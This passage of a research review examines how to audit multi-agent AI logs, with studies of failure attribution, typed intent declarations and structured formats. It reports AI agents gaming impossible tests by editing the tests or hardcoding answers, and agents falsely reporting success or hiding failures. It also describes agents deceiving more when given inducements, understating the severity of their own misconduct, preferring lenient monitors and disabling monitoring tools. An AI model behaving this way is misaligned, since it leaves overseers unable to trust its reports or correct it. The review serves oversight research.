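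Results on the Who&When Pro benchmark stand out, with the faulty step correctly identified in almost three out of four runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), its designers took successful runs, injected a single error into each and kept only those that then failed, so they know the cause of each failure without needing an annotator. But Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that the injected errors are easy to recognise. They trained a simple classifier that judges each step only by the words of its reasoning, without seeing the rest of the run. It picked out the faulty step in all 311 runs from one agent system and in 95.2 percent of 3,276 runs from another. A high score on this benchmark therefore doesn't prove that a method has traced failures back through the run.

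The high step score may also reflect which runs it includes. *DeFA* (2026) notes that the benchmark's official protocol excludes single-agent systems from the score for naming the agent. More than half of the text runs come from one single-agent system, where the classifier was right 95.2 percent of the time. The results on TraceElephant are a better guide to real investigations because nobody planted the failures in it.

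Xu and Gao's audit also supports keeping the agents' reasoning. When they removed it from the 311 runs, three general-purpose models lost between 42 and 46 percentage points. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 58.8 percent to about 15 percent. Rewording the reasoning at the faulty step barely affected the two models tested this way, so those models seem to have relied on the content of the reasoning and not on odd phrasing left by the injection. An unplanned mistake may leave less for a reader to catch. The storage agent's one line of reasoning, for example, contains no false statement.

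### What each agent received

The logs in Who&When record what agents produced but not what they were given. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21 percent of the runs, this omission prevents a developer from reliably determining which agent was at fault. For TraceElephant, they placed software between the agents and their models to record everything each agent received at each step, including its instructions, the earlier messages it could see and any tool results.

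Chen and colleagues then had GPT-4o, an older model, search the logs for the error. With complete logs, it identified the right agent in 65.9 percent of runs and the right step in 30.3 percent. When they removed the inputs and the description of the system, the scores fell to 54 and 17 percent. Most of the drop in the step score came from removing the inputs, which alone lowered it to 19 percent. They also let the model rerun the system from a suspected step with the supposed mistake corrected, which raised the step score to 33.3 percent.

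In the exports case, an auditor would not know whether the storage agent saw the analyst's own request or only the coordinating agent's version of it. A chronological list of messages proves that the request existed, but not that the storage agent received it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns of a related problem when agents work in parallel: if the log orders steps by finish time, the agent that finished last can appear to have caused a conflict that began elsewhere.

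These results support keeping more text, since most of the missing inputs are prose. But the messages alone aren't enough. Agents don't normally write down everything they're shown, so the harness has to record those inputs.

### Rebuilding the log as a graph

Another approach is to turn the log into a causal graph, in which arrows connect each step to the earlier steps that influenced it. An investigator can then start from the failure and follow the arrows back. Luo and colleagues reran one such method, CHIEF, on Who&When with two models. It identified the right step in 29.4 and 31.5 percent of runs, compared with 17.4 and 9.8 percent when the same models read the log once with simple instructions, but it used more than eight times as many tokens. A method that also read the log once, but guided the model's reasoning better, reached 37.5 and 40.8 percent with about as many tokens as the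 simple reading.

One weakness of such graphs is that a language model has to infer many of the arrows from the text, and a wrong arrow leads the search astray. Luo and colleagues' own method, CoLFA, looks for connections that simple rules can detect:

1. It starts from the agent that produced the final answer and looks for the steps that assigned work to it, using a recipient's name or a delegation call where the log has one.
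2. It links steps that share a distinctive number, identifier or quotation, ignoring items that appear in more than about a quarter of the log.
3. It gives a language model the linked steps in detail, with a brief overview of the whole run, and asks for the decisive step in a single call.

CoLFA identified the right step in 44.6 and 46.7 percent of runs with the same two models, and used fewer tokens than the simple reading. When Luo and colleagues gave the models the complete text of every step, with the same instructions, accuracy fell to 37.0 and 39.1 percent. A complete record is still worth storing, but a model may interpret it more accurately when given selected parts.

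CoLFA depends partly on how well the log identifies hand-offs. If the log doesn't record who assigned a task, CoLFA falls back on the most recent earlier message in which another agent mentioned the recipient by name. A fixed field for the recipient would remove this guesswork. Luo and colleagues didn't test how much that would improve the results.

### When experts disagree

The scores count only one answer per run as correct, but experts often disagree on which one. The three TraceElephant annotators' initial agreement was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the decisive step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They then settled their disagreements by discussion.

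*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) preserved its annotators' disagreements. Three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure in each of 289 runs. All three agreed on only 16.2 percent of the steps that anyone marked. Only two agreed on 27.8 percent, and a single expert marked the other 56.1 percent. The experts sometimes differed over what the agents should have done. In one example, one analyst considers an agent's decision to write code a mistake because they expect it to search the web first, while another considers the decision reasonable.

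Tests with one permitted answer make language models look worse than they are, according to In and colleagues. They asked each model for several answers, ranked the steps by how often the model chose them, and compared that ranking with the experts'. Every model did better than a random ranking. This measure is more forgiving than requiring the exact step, but it may suit an investigator who wants a short list of places to look.

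One expert reviewing the deleted exports might blame the vague hand-off, another the failure to list the folders, and a third the overly broad path. A target field would help them see what the storage agent intended to delete, but they would still need a rule specifying which agent was responsible for checking for other people's files.

Some failures have no decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) covers 596 failed runs of simulated customer service. Naagarajan and Streif replayed each run against a copy of the database and looked for the first change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 runs (11.1 percent) had one. In most of the others, the agent had given up while the task was still possible. Annotators of such a run have to choose a step by convention, usually one near the end. On these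 data, a rule that always named the last step, whatever the run contained, was right 67 to 96 percent of the time.

Prose may not even reveal that a run failed. In the same study, Naagarajan and Streif used a model with 24 billion parameters to judge whether each run had succeeded, and it classified 99 percent of them as failures. Its confidence scores separated failures from successes no better than chance. Success depended on the final state of the database, and an agent could end a successful run and a failed one with the same polite message. A stronger model might do better, but it would still need evidence of the run's effects on the database.

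### A decision in prose and in a tag

None of these tests compares free text with fixed fields, because no method had typed declarations to read. A poker study, *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026), provides a more direct comparison. Language models played Texas Hold'em, and Wang checked whether they did what they had said they would do. On the relevant prompts, an agent explained its reasoning, wrote a line beginning "DECISION" with one of four values (fold, check, call or raise), and then gave its action in a form the game could carry out.

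Wang used two programs to extract the stated decision. The first, a simple one, searched the prose for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last one it found. The second read the decision tag. The table shows how often the decision each program extracted contradicted the agent's action, and the share of replies in which each program found a decision.

| Model | Contradictions found in prose | Prose the parser could read | Contradictions found with tag | Tags the program could read |
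|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 51% | 0.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 76% | 1.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | Too few to measure | 0.7% | 1.4% | 62% |

Most of the contradictions in the prose were parser errors. An agent weighing its options may mention calling and raising in the same sentence, and the last phrase the parser matches isn't necessarily the agent's choice. DeepSeek-Reasoner kept its reasoning in a separate field, so the parser found a decision in only three of its replies. Some of its replies also lacked a tag, because it sometimes ended its turn before writing one.

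Wang calls the parser naive and limits the claim to this way of extracting decisions. Wang did not test a language model as the reader, and a good one would probably make far fewer mistakes. The study therefore shows that a simple program can fail to extract decisions from prose, but not that an auditor would fail.

Two other features of the study make the gap harder to interpret. The confidence interval for Haiku's result is much narrower with the tag than with the parser, which suggests that the two figures come from runs of different sizes, so Flash-Lite is probably the cleaner comparison. The agents also wrote the tag shortly before the action, so they may have had to do little more than repeat themselves for the two to agree. An agent has more opportunity to make a mistake when it declares a target and then writes a complicated shell command.

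### When the reasons don't lead to the decision

Wang's second test concerned the step from reasoning to decision. Agents had to fill in four labelled lines:

- their estimated chance of winning, called equity;
- the pot odds, which are the cost of calling divided by the pot plus that cost;
- a rule for choosing an action;
- the decision.

Under the rule, the agent had to fold if its equity was below the pot odds, raise if its equity was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. In one reply, Haiku faced a bet of 10 with 50 in the pot, which gives pot odds of 10/60, or 0.167. Its equity was 0.42, so it should have raised. Haiku copied out the rule and then called, explaining that the hand had only "marginal strength".

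Haiku made this kind of error in 218 of 1,928 readable decisions, or 11.3 percent. In all but one of these, it chose a more cautious action than its own rule required. DeepSeek-Reasoner made the error in 3.1 percent of decisions, so the rate varies by model. In a separate comparison, Haiku's rate fell from 13.9 to 6.8 percent when Wang told it to apply the rule mechanically.

These errors matter for any log that includes reasons. Haiku almost always carried out the decision it declared, so a check of the tag against the action would pass even when the decision didn't follow from the stated reasons. A reader who saw only the sentence about marginal strength might well have accepted it. The labelled lines made the mismatch easy to find because software could redo the comparison, but most work has no equivalent of pot odds to recalculate.

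### Structured and free-text audit reports

The other comparison concerns reports that auditors write, not logs that agents keep of their own intent. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, built simulated office workflows in which agents can each act reasonably but together break a company rule. In one, service agents gave a customer credits that were each within their own limits but together exceeded the company's cap.

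Ma and colleagues gave an auditing agent the records of 100 runs, 44 of which contained a known failure. The agent had to report each problem in a fixed format that gave the point where the agents interacted, the path of the error, the resulting violation and the steps that proved it. Software checked that every cited step existed and that every quotation was exact. For comparison, the same model was given a short prompt and wrote free-text reports on the same records.

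| Auditor model | Report | Known failures flagged | Findings | Findings with fully traceable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Structured | 44 of 44 | 81 | 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Structured | 44 of 44 | 85 | 83 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Structured | 41 of 44 | 73 | 70 |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | Structured | 18 of 44 | 28 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Free text | 44 of 44 | 87 | 42 |

The free-text auditor found as many of the known failures as the best structured ones. Its reports were harder to check, because 55 of the 100 gave no step numbers, but they included an average of about 11 quotations per finding, which a patient reader could have searched for in the record. The difference isn't due to the format alone, because the structured auditor also had special tools for searching the record and software that checked its reports before it submitted them, and the free-text auditor had neither.

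As an auditor, Grok 4.20 produced 97 correctly formatted reports out of 100 but missed more than half of the known failures. It missed them because it issued commands to inspect the evidence, waited less than a second and declared the run clean before the results arrived. An empty list of findings looks the same whether the auditor searched carefully or not at all. Ma and colleagues could tell the difference only because the harness had recorded the auditor's tool calls.

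The audits also found errors that would be easy to miss in the conversation. In one run, an agent with no tool for changing accounts closed a ticket with a note that the customer had been granted priority support and a fixed rate. The next agent told the customer that the priority support was in place. A later agent called the concessions "confirmed still active", although it had just looked up the account and found no record of either. Both later agents had taken an earlier agent's words as evidence of an action, and only the empty lookup result contradicted them.

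In another workflow, an assistant passed employees' questions to a specialist agent without saying what each employee was allowed to know. Restricted information reached the wrong person in 70 of 90 runs. The auditor traced one of these leaks to the hand-off. The repair made four fields compulsory: the requester, the person or project in question, the information the requester may see, and the question itself. None of 20 new runs leaked anything, but the repair went beyond improving the record, because the harness also supplied the permissions from the company's policy and refused incomplete hand-offs. Ma and colleagues tested the repair with only one model.

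Ordinary logs give an auditor less information. Ma and colleagues ran their auditor on 100 logs from a public collection covering seven agent frameworks, and every log had at least one step that didn't identify its recipient. They told the auditor not to infer any policies or permissions that the log didn't contain. It reported 29 findings, all with traceable evidence, but we don't know how many errors it missed because nobody compared the findings with a list of known errors.

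### The problem of volume

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was far larger than any of these test cases. Brian Kuan describes roughly 17,600 actions, more than a hundred times the 156-step average of a LongRCA run. The experts in the study by In and colleagues took about 31 minutes to annotate each hand-designed run. Those runs averaged 33 steps, so the experts spent nearly a minute per step. At that pace, one person would need about 275 hours, or seven working weeks, to read 17,600 actions once.

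Longer logs also seem harder for software. With the same model, CoLFA named the right step in 54.8 percent of Who&When's short runs, which average about 9 steps, and in 29.3 percent of its longer ones, which average about 52. On LongRCA the figure was 23.6 percent, and the average guess was 35 steps away from the right step. The runs also differ in ways other than length, since they come from different systems and the models received the correct answer to the task only on Who&When. But these results give no reason to think that a model could reliably pick out one decisive action from 17,600.

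Fixed fields could narrow the search. If the agents had recorded a type and a target for each action, software could have listed every change outside the assigned targets before anyone read the reasoning. No one has tried this on the Hugging Face records.

Ma and colleagues tested something similar on their 100 runs. They gave the auditor an index of which agents, tools and documents had interacted, in what order, with no summary of what anyone had written. The auditor found all 44 known failures both with and without the index, but read 21.9 percent fewer tokens with it. On runs of this size, the index therefore reduced how much the auditor read but did not improve its accuracy.

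## Whether agents do what they declare

A typed declaration helps an auditor only if it is good evidence of what the agent did. To test how much declarations reveal, Bobadilla and colleagues used EPISTEME, their harness that runs a command only after the agent has given a type and a reason.

### Tasks that only cheating can pass

The researchers needed runs in which an agent had definitely cheated. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, had created suitable tasks by altering the tests in ordinary programming exercises to contradict the instructions. In one exercise, a function has to count the numbers in a range that are divisible by k and have as many even digits as odd ones. Between 10 and 20, with k = 3, the answer is 2 (12 and 18), but the altered test expects 3. Other tasks contain two tests that expect different results from the same input. No function that follows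 the instructions can pass, so an honest agent should report the faulty test.

An agent can cheat by editing the test file or by tailoring its code to the faulty test, for example by returning 3 whenever it receives the test's exact numbers. *Truthgate* (2026), which uses some of the same tasks, notes that ordinary coding benchmarks are also open to cheating because they run their tests on files that the agent controls.

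Bobadilla and colleagues gave 206 of these tasks to two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Mistral Large 3. Each agent worked alone, with up to three attempts and an hour per task. EPISTEME recorded its findings without acting on them. Of the 412 runs, 400 finished, and mechanical rules identified cheating in 49 of those. The agent had changed the tests in 16 of these 49 runs and tailored its code to the tests in the other 33.

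Two people then read the agents' declared reasons for the calls that carried out each cheat. They judged whether any reason disclosed the cheat, without knowing which model had written the reasons or what EPISTEME's checker had found. They agreed on 46 of the 49 runs and settled the other three by discussion. The researchers counted a run as exposed if a reason disclosed the cheat or if the effects contradicted the declared type.

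| Model | Finished runs | Runs with cheating | Disclosed by a reason | Type contradicted | Exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 197 | 18 | 14 | 1 | 14 (78%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 203 | 31 | 30 | 2 | 30 (97%) |
| Both | 400 | 49 | 44 | 3 | 44 (90%) |

### Reasons exposed the cheating, and types added nothing

EPISTEME would have exposed the same 90 percent of runs if it had collected only the free-text reasons, but only 6 percent if it had collected only the types. In one reason, for example, an agent announced that it would replace a formula with "a hardcoded lookup table of expected values" to pass the tests. The type check found contradictions in three runs, where the agent had edited the test file with a shell command that it had declared as read-only or as a revert. In all three, the agent had already disclosed the cheat in its reason.

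The experiment therefore supports requiring a reason more than it supports the closed vocabulary. This is awkward for the theory behind typed declarations, because the reason field is the one that software can't check and that Singh's objection applies to.

The type check was not fully tested, because all 33 runs with tailored code made their changes through file tools, and EPISTEME doesn't require agents to declare a type for those. Requiring one might not have helped much. An agent that writes a lookup table into its code is making a lasting change, so it could truthfully declare "change-state", the same type an agent could declare when writing an honest solution.

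The types were more useful for describing how the agents worked. The two models declared 96.3 percent of their 3,714 shell commands read-only. Reading made up 54 percent of Qwen's calls but 25 percent of Mistral's, and Qwen ran a test or an experiment immediately after 73 percent of its changes. A company could use such figures to spot runs that depart from an agent's usual pattern, although Bobadilla and colleagues didn't test this.

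The 90 percent is also hard to interpret because the researchers didn't check how much an ordinary transcript of the same runs would have revealed. An agent willing to mention a lookup table in a required field might well have mentioned it anyway. Zhong and colleagues found that language-model monitors detected 86 to 89 percent of cheating on their version of these programming exercises without any declarations, but they used different models and methods, so the figures don't show which approach is better. On larger, multi-file tasks, their monitors caught only 42 to 65 percent. Declared reasons might add more there, but EPISTEME's trial didn't include such tasks.

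The raters also read reasons only from runs known to contain cheating, so the study doesn't show how many honest runs a reviewer would wrongly suspect. The study tested only single agents, so it included no hand-offs.

The biggest doubt is whether the agents had any reason to hide their cheating. They had been asked to follow the description and make the tests pass, and EPISTEME did nothing to stop them when they cheated, so they may not have seen a lookup table as misconduct. Zhong and colleagues found that on tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time under loose instructions but only 1 percent when told to stop and explain any faulty test. An agent that cheats despite a clear prohibition might describe its work less frankly, but EPISTEME's trial didn't test this.

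It may also matter whether anyone reads the declarations. *Intent Contracts*, a 2026 comparison, found that unread declarations did not achieve the same result as those read by a reviewer.

### The five runs that escaped

In three of the five runs that neither check caught, the agent edited a test and gave a reason that described the problem but not the edit. In one run, the reason was "The test expecting 0 is incorrect." That was true, and an honest agent might have written the same sentence before reporting the incorrect test to the user.

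In the other two runs, the agent changed its implementation and gave only a general reason. One implementation had fixed answers for three of the test inputs. The other had no code aimed at a particular test. It passed the faulty test because of a simplification that was wrong in general, which could be an honest mistake.

None of the reasons quoted from these runs is a lie. They passed because EPISTEME requires a reason to have 20 characters but doesn't require it to mention the act. The storage agent's reason in the exports case, "The user no longer needs these files", likewise describes the user's situation and leaves out the deletion. A schema could have separate fields for what will change and why, so that an agent could omit the edit only by leaving it out of the field meant for it.

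A reviewer could have caught the three test edits without any declaration by checking which files had changed. EPISTEME flags changes to any file that the operator has protected, but the researchers didn't count these flags as exposure. In four of the 49 runs, the benchmark's own test file was too broken to run, so changing it may have been a legitimate repair. Excluding those four runs, the exposure rate is 89 percent.

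### How often words and acts differ

Outside an experiment on cheating, a declaration and an act can differ in at least four ways:

- **Wrong tool:** the storage agent declares that it will move the files to an archive, but calls the delete tool.
- **Wrong parameters:** it declares exports/tmp/ as its target, but the call covers every path that begins with exports/tmp.
- **Declared but not done:** it announces a deletion that never happens.
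- **Done but not declared:** it deletes the analyst's 38 files as declared, along with 23 that it didn't mention.

Nobody seems to have measured all four on the same agents. The closest figure for wrong tools is from the poker study, where models took a different action from the one they declared in less than 2 percent of readable cases. However, choosing among four moves is much easier than choosing the right tool for an office task.

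Wrong parameters aren't always the agent's fault, because a call passes through several programs before it executes, and each may interpret quotation marks, backslashes or line breaks differently. For instance, an agent may write console.log("test") while the receiving program gets console.log(test), which means something else. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 47,828 shell calls that developers' coding agents had made on Windows. They replayed the calls with a substitute program that recorded what arrived without executing it.

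The software had altered 1,199 of the calls, or about 2.5 percent. It had altered 12.0 percent of the calls to Claude Code's Bash tool that contained code, special characters or long text. Most alterations involved pairs of backslashes, and in 80.7 percent of those cases the wrong action ran without an error message. On Linux, all calls that the harness passed directly to the shell arrived intact.

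An altered call could make an honest agent look dishonest. If the storage agent declared the right folder and wrote a correct call, but software between the agent and the program widened the path, the effects would contradict the declaration through no fault of the agent. Yang and colleagues found that a language model reading transcripts blamed the agent for 97 of 102 failures, although human annotators and further tests traced 56 of them to the intervening software. An auditor therefore needs to know what the program received as well as what the agent sent.

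The other two mismatches have been easier to study in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that come with a description for reviewers. The description is a report on the work and not a declaration made beforehand, but comparing it with the code shows how well agents' words match their effects. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, did this for 23,247 pull requests by five agents. Their score checks three things:

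- whether the length of the description suits the size of the change;
- whether the kinds of file it mentions, such as tests, really changed;
- whether its wording fits the type of task.

By this score, 1.7 percent of the pull requests were badly mismatched, ranging from 0.4 percent for Devin to 8.7 percent for GitHub Copilot. On a sample the researchers labelled by hand, however, about a quarter of the pull requests the score flagged were false positives, and it missed 45 percent of the clear mismatches. Still, *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also concluded that agents' descriptions generally match their edits.

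Gong and colleagues then classified 432 pull requests that were at least partly mismatched. In 45.4 percent, the description claimed changes that the agent hadn't made, and in 22.0 percent it left out significant changes. Another 18.8 percent had placeholder text or were otherwise incomplete. The researchers advise reviewers to check that the proposed change isn't empty and to look for markers of unfinished work. Some of the missing changes may therefore be plans that an agent announced and never carried out. A declaration made before acting would have the same problem, so a log should record whether each declared act took place.

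Reviewers accepted 28.3 percent of the badly mismatched pull requests, compared with 80.0 percent of the rest. They may have noticed the mismatch, or the work itself may have been worse.

### False reports of success

Some agents report success when they have clear evidence of failure. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, define the behaviour by comparing the agent's final report, R, with the full record of what happened, τ. Let g be the user's goal, and let Φ be 1 for success and 0 for failure. The agent misleads the user when

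Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

which means that the report indicates success and the record shows failure. This definition doesn't depend on the agent's motive, so an auditor with a complete record could apply it.

The researchers gave 11 models 200 tasks with obstacles such as a broken file reader. When the models couldn't open the file they needed, they answered without mentioning the failure in an average of 62.5 percent of runs. When asked to download a document that didn't exist, they made up a file and presented it as the real one in an average of 45 percent of runs. These were 2025 models, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

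Many of their tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list. In three models with high rates of hidden failure, removing this requirement reduced the rate from 87.5 to 47.5 percent, from 95.0 to 72.5 percent and from 87.5 to 52.5 percent. If every permitted value implies that the task succeeded, an agent that failed can only break the format or invent an answer. The schema for a log of intent therefore needs a value for "could not do this" or "the request doesn't make sense".

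Zhong and colleagues found something similar when they let agents stop and flag a task for a person. On the larger tasks with contradictory tests, the cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 percent for o3, another OpenAI model. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

Newer models still misreport, and how often they do so depends heavily on the circumstances. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,532 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair have the same facts and tools, but one adds an inducement to deceive, such as a reward, a threat, conflicting goals or a lack of checking. A language model judged whether each agent had misrepresented what it knew, and its verdicts agreed with people's on 97 percent of a sample. The table gives the range across nine models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

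| Task | Deceptive without inducement | Deceptive with inducement | Average with inducement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the results | 2.2–23.8% | 27.1–80.6% | 51.3% |
| Coding | 1.6–22.2% | 10.7–68.1% | 37.3% |
| Long tasks with progress reports | 1.5–58.3% | 47.8–99.6% | 87.0% |

Good behaviour under ordinary conditions poorly predicted behaviour under inducement. On the long tasks, Grok 4.5's rate of misbehaviour rose from 3.1 percent under ordinary conditions to 99.6 percent under inducement. The inducements are artificial, but one closely resembles a log of unchecked declarations. In that case, the system checks that the attachments are present but does not verify the agent's claim to have reviewed them.

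Xu and colleagues suggest that rates were lowest in coding because tests there can expose a false claim. That explanation would support checking declarations against effects, but the evidence is mixed. With inducement, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 deceived more often in coding (68.1 and 64.4 percent) than in tool use (about 36 percent each). The tasks also differ in many ways besides how easy they are to check.

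A false report can also be an honest mistake. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, agents reported 665 of 949 failed runs as complete, but in some of these the software had altered a correct call without producing an error.

In multi-agent systems, an agent may give a false report to another agent. *LH-Deception* (2025) simulates this with a performer agent that carries out a series of tasks and a supervisor agent that evaluates its progress. The performer is rewarded for satisfying the supervisor, which gives it a reason to hide errors. The supervisor may then pass the false report on as fact. The service agents studied by Ma and colleagues did something similar when they repeated a promise of priority support that nobody had put in place.

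### Asking agents to report themselves

Agents could also be asked to report in the log when they break a rule. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) tested whether models would do so, using 150 tasks that each contained a temptation. Some were maths or science questions with a suggested answer or what looked like a leaked one. Others were requests for advice that included personal details, such as the user's age, which might improperly influence the response.

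The four models could call a tool that alerted either an AI monitor or a human one. The tool had six fields:

- the type of misconduct;
- the reason for considering it misconduct;
- its severity (low, medium or high);
- an exact quotation as evidence;
- a summary;
- the reason for choosing this monitor over the other.

A separate model, GPT-5, read each whole session and decided which cases warranted a report.

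When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16 percent of the cases that warranted a report. When the researchers required at least one call to the monitoring tools, the number of reports rose to 87 percent of the number of such cases. When they told the models that their evaluation depended on making a call, it rose to 147 percent. That is more reports than there were cases to report, so a higher count didn't mean that the models were identifying the right cases.

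Golchin and Wetter state that the models never reported high-severity misconduct, but their detailed results show that the models did file reports on 478 cases that the judge rated medium or high. The models labelled 474 of these "low", and no model ever chose "high". So they sometimes reported misconduct but understated its severity.

The models did better at naming the type. Two of them identified every report about being swayed by a suggested answer and 95 to 99 percent of those about using a leaked one, but gpt-oss-120b got only 32 to 42 percent of the leaked-answer cases right. A schema might therefore ask an agent to describe what it is doing and let software or a person judge how bad that is.

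Some of the disagreement over severity may come from the judge, although it used the same definitions as the models. For example, adapting financial advice to a 68-year-old is often sensible, so a model could reasonably consider it a minor fault or none at all.

The field for choosing a monitor gives another reason to treat free-text explanations with care. Models often wrote that they preferred the AI monitor because it was more efficient or less of a burden, though the tool descriptions mentioned neither. In another version, which offered an AI monitor and junior, senior and lead human monitors, the models mostly chose the AI or the junior and almost never the lead. Golchin and Wetter conclude that models prefer the most lenient monitor, but a model whose "low" label was sincere might also have judged a junior reviewer sufficient.

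These models reported 16 percent of warranted cases when they had a choice, whereas the agents in EPISTEME disclosed 90 percent of their cheating. The models and tasks differed, but the agents were also asked different questions. EPISTEME has agents state what they are about to do and why, which they can do without admitting fault. Reporting misconduct requires an agent to recognise that it has broken a rule and to volunteer the fact. This suggests that a log should record agents' answers to neutral questions about every action instead of relying on confessions.

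Training may also help. According to Golchin and Wetter, Bruce Lee and colleagues (2026) trained agents to report their own scheming with a tool call, which reduced undetected scheming more than comparable outside monitors did. But an agent shouldn't be able to turn such a system off. When Golchin and Wetter gave models a tool for disabling the monitors and made the first calls fail, DeepSeek-V4-Pro used the tool in 47 percent of runs with two monitors.

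### Why no check can catch every false declaration

Better checks would catch more false declarations, but Rice's theorem implies that no check can catch them all in advance. If a checker could always tell whether a program will ever touch a file outside its declared target, it could also tell whether any program P that touches no files ever finishes. It would check a new program that runs P and then deletes a file outside the target, which breaks its declaration only if P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine for every program whether it finishes, so such a checker can't exist.

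In *AgenticOS*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply this limit to agents. They define "intent drift" as a mismatch between the task an agent declares and what it is really trying to do. In their example, an agent declares that it will analyse data, but its code scans the network and looks for passwords to steal. They conclude that analysing the code beforehand can't completely rule out intent drift.

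Software can still check simple cases, such as deleting a file by its path. A checker can also reject any program it can't analyse, if the operator accepts that it will reject many harmless ones too.

EPISTEME avoids the problem by checking effects after the command has run, but it can miss effects that come later. If an agent saves a script that another program will run next month, the comparison today shows one new file, not what the script will do when it runs.

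### Limiting what a false declaration can do

Because checks will miss some false declarations, Zhao and colleagues propose making undeclared acts hard to carry out. AgenticOS is their design for an operating system in which an agent can use only what it has declared:

1. Before it starts, the agent submits a manifest. This is a structured declaration of the documents it will read, the places it will write to, the web domains and tools it needs, and the points at which a person must approve.
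2. The system builds an environment with functions for those purposes only. If the manifest doesn't mention the network, the environment contains no function for using it.
3. Every call cites the declared permission that it relies on. Software outside the agent's environment checks the call against the manifest and logs it.
4. A separate gateway carries out any action on the outside world. It also holds the passwords and keys, so the agent never has them.

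The agent that declared data analysis could still intend to scan the network, but it would have no function to do it. In the exports case, a manifest could have listed exports/tmp/ as the only folder where the storage agent could delete files. The finance team's 23 files would then have been safe even if the agent had written the same faulty call.

In this design, a declaration works as a permission, so it no longer has to be evidence of the agent's purpose. An agent that declares too little can't do its job, so there is an incentive to declare too much, as with declared targets. Zhao and colleagues assume that manifests and approvals come from a trusted source, so someone still has to decide how broad each one should be.

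An agent could also misuse permitted functions by combining them. It might fetch confidential data, have a model summarise it, write the summary into a document and send the document out, and the manifest would allow every step. Zhao and colleagues propose labelling data by source and tracking the labels, so that the system could block the final message or ask a person to approve it. They accept that some leaks would remain, because an agent can signal through the timing or length of permitted messages.

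AgenticOS is a concept, and Zhao and colleagues report no experiment with it. Existing software would need changes to run inside it, and agents couldn't run arbitrary commands, which coding agents do constantly. The approach seems better suited to a storage agent with a few well-defined jobs than to one that has to work out what a job requires while doing it.

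## What fixed fields cost in accuracy, tokens and time

Even truthful declarations might not be worth requiring if filling them in made agents worse at their work or much more expensive to run. Researchers have measured the effect on performance mainly with mathematics problems and logic puzzles. They define the "format tax" as a model's score when it answers freely minus its score on the same tasks when it must use a set format. If a model solves 90 of 100 problems in prose but only 84 in JSON, a common format made up of named fields, the format tax is 6 points.

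### How constrained decoding works

The simplest way to get a format is to ask for it in the prompt, check the reply and ask again if it is malformed. *Prove What You Can* (2026), which tested models on logic problems, combined this method with the model providers' JSON settings and repeated the request for only 34 of 4,085 replies. Small models are less reliable. In *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026), agents built on a 7-billion-parameter model produced malformed JSON 30 to 40 percent of the time, and the next agent received fragments of JSON mixed with stray reasoning.

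Constrained decoding guarantees a well-formed reply by intervening while the model writes. At each step, a model gives every possible next token a probability. The software blocks the tokens that would break the format and rescales the rest:

p′(x) = p(x) / Z if the format permits token x, and 0 if it doesn't

Z is the total probability of the permitted tokens. Suppose the storage agent has reached the type field of its declaration, and each label is a single token. The model gives "delete" a probability of 0.5, "change-state" 0.3, "cleanup" 0.1, and other words 0.1 in total. EPISTEME's vocabulary contains only "change-state" and "cleanup", so Z is 0.4. After rescaling, "change-state" has a probability of 0.75 and "cleanup" 0.25. The declaration will always be well formed, but it may be wrong, and it won't show that the model gave "delete" the highest probability.

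Constrained decoding checks only one token ahead, so it can allow a token that leads to an awkward continuation. Many researchers therefore assumed that it caused the format tax and tried to fix the problem by designing better decoders.

### Whether the instruction or the decoder does the damage

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the two possible causes. It tested ten models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. Each model answered freely, then in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, with and without constrained decoding. The table gives the average change in accuracy across the three tests.

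| Model | Accuracy when answering freely | Change when asked for a format | Change when the decoder also enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
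| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The first six models are open-weight, and all of them lost accuracy. The last four are closed, and only the oldest of them, GPT-5 nano, lost accuracy when merely asked for a format. GPT-5.4 nano did badly when the decoder enforced XML, Markdown or LaTeX, often writing a placeholder instead of the answer, but its scores stayed close to normal with JSON.

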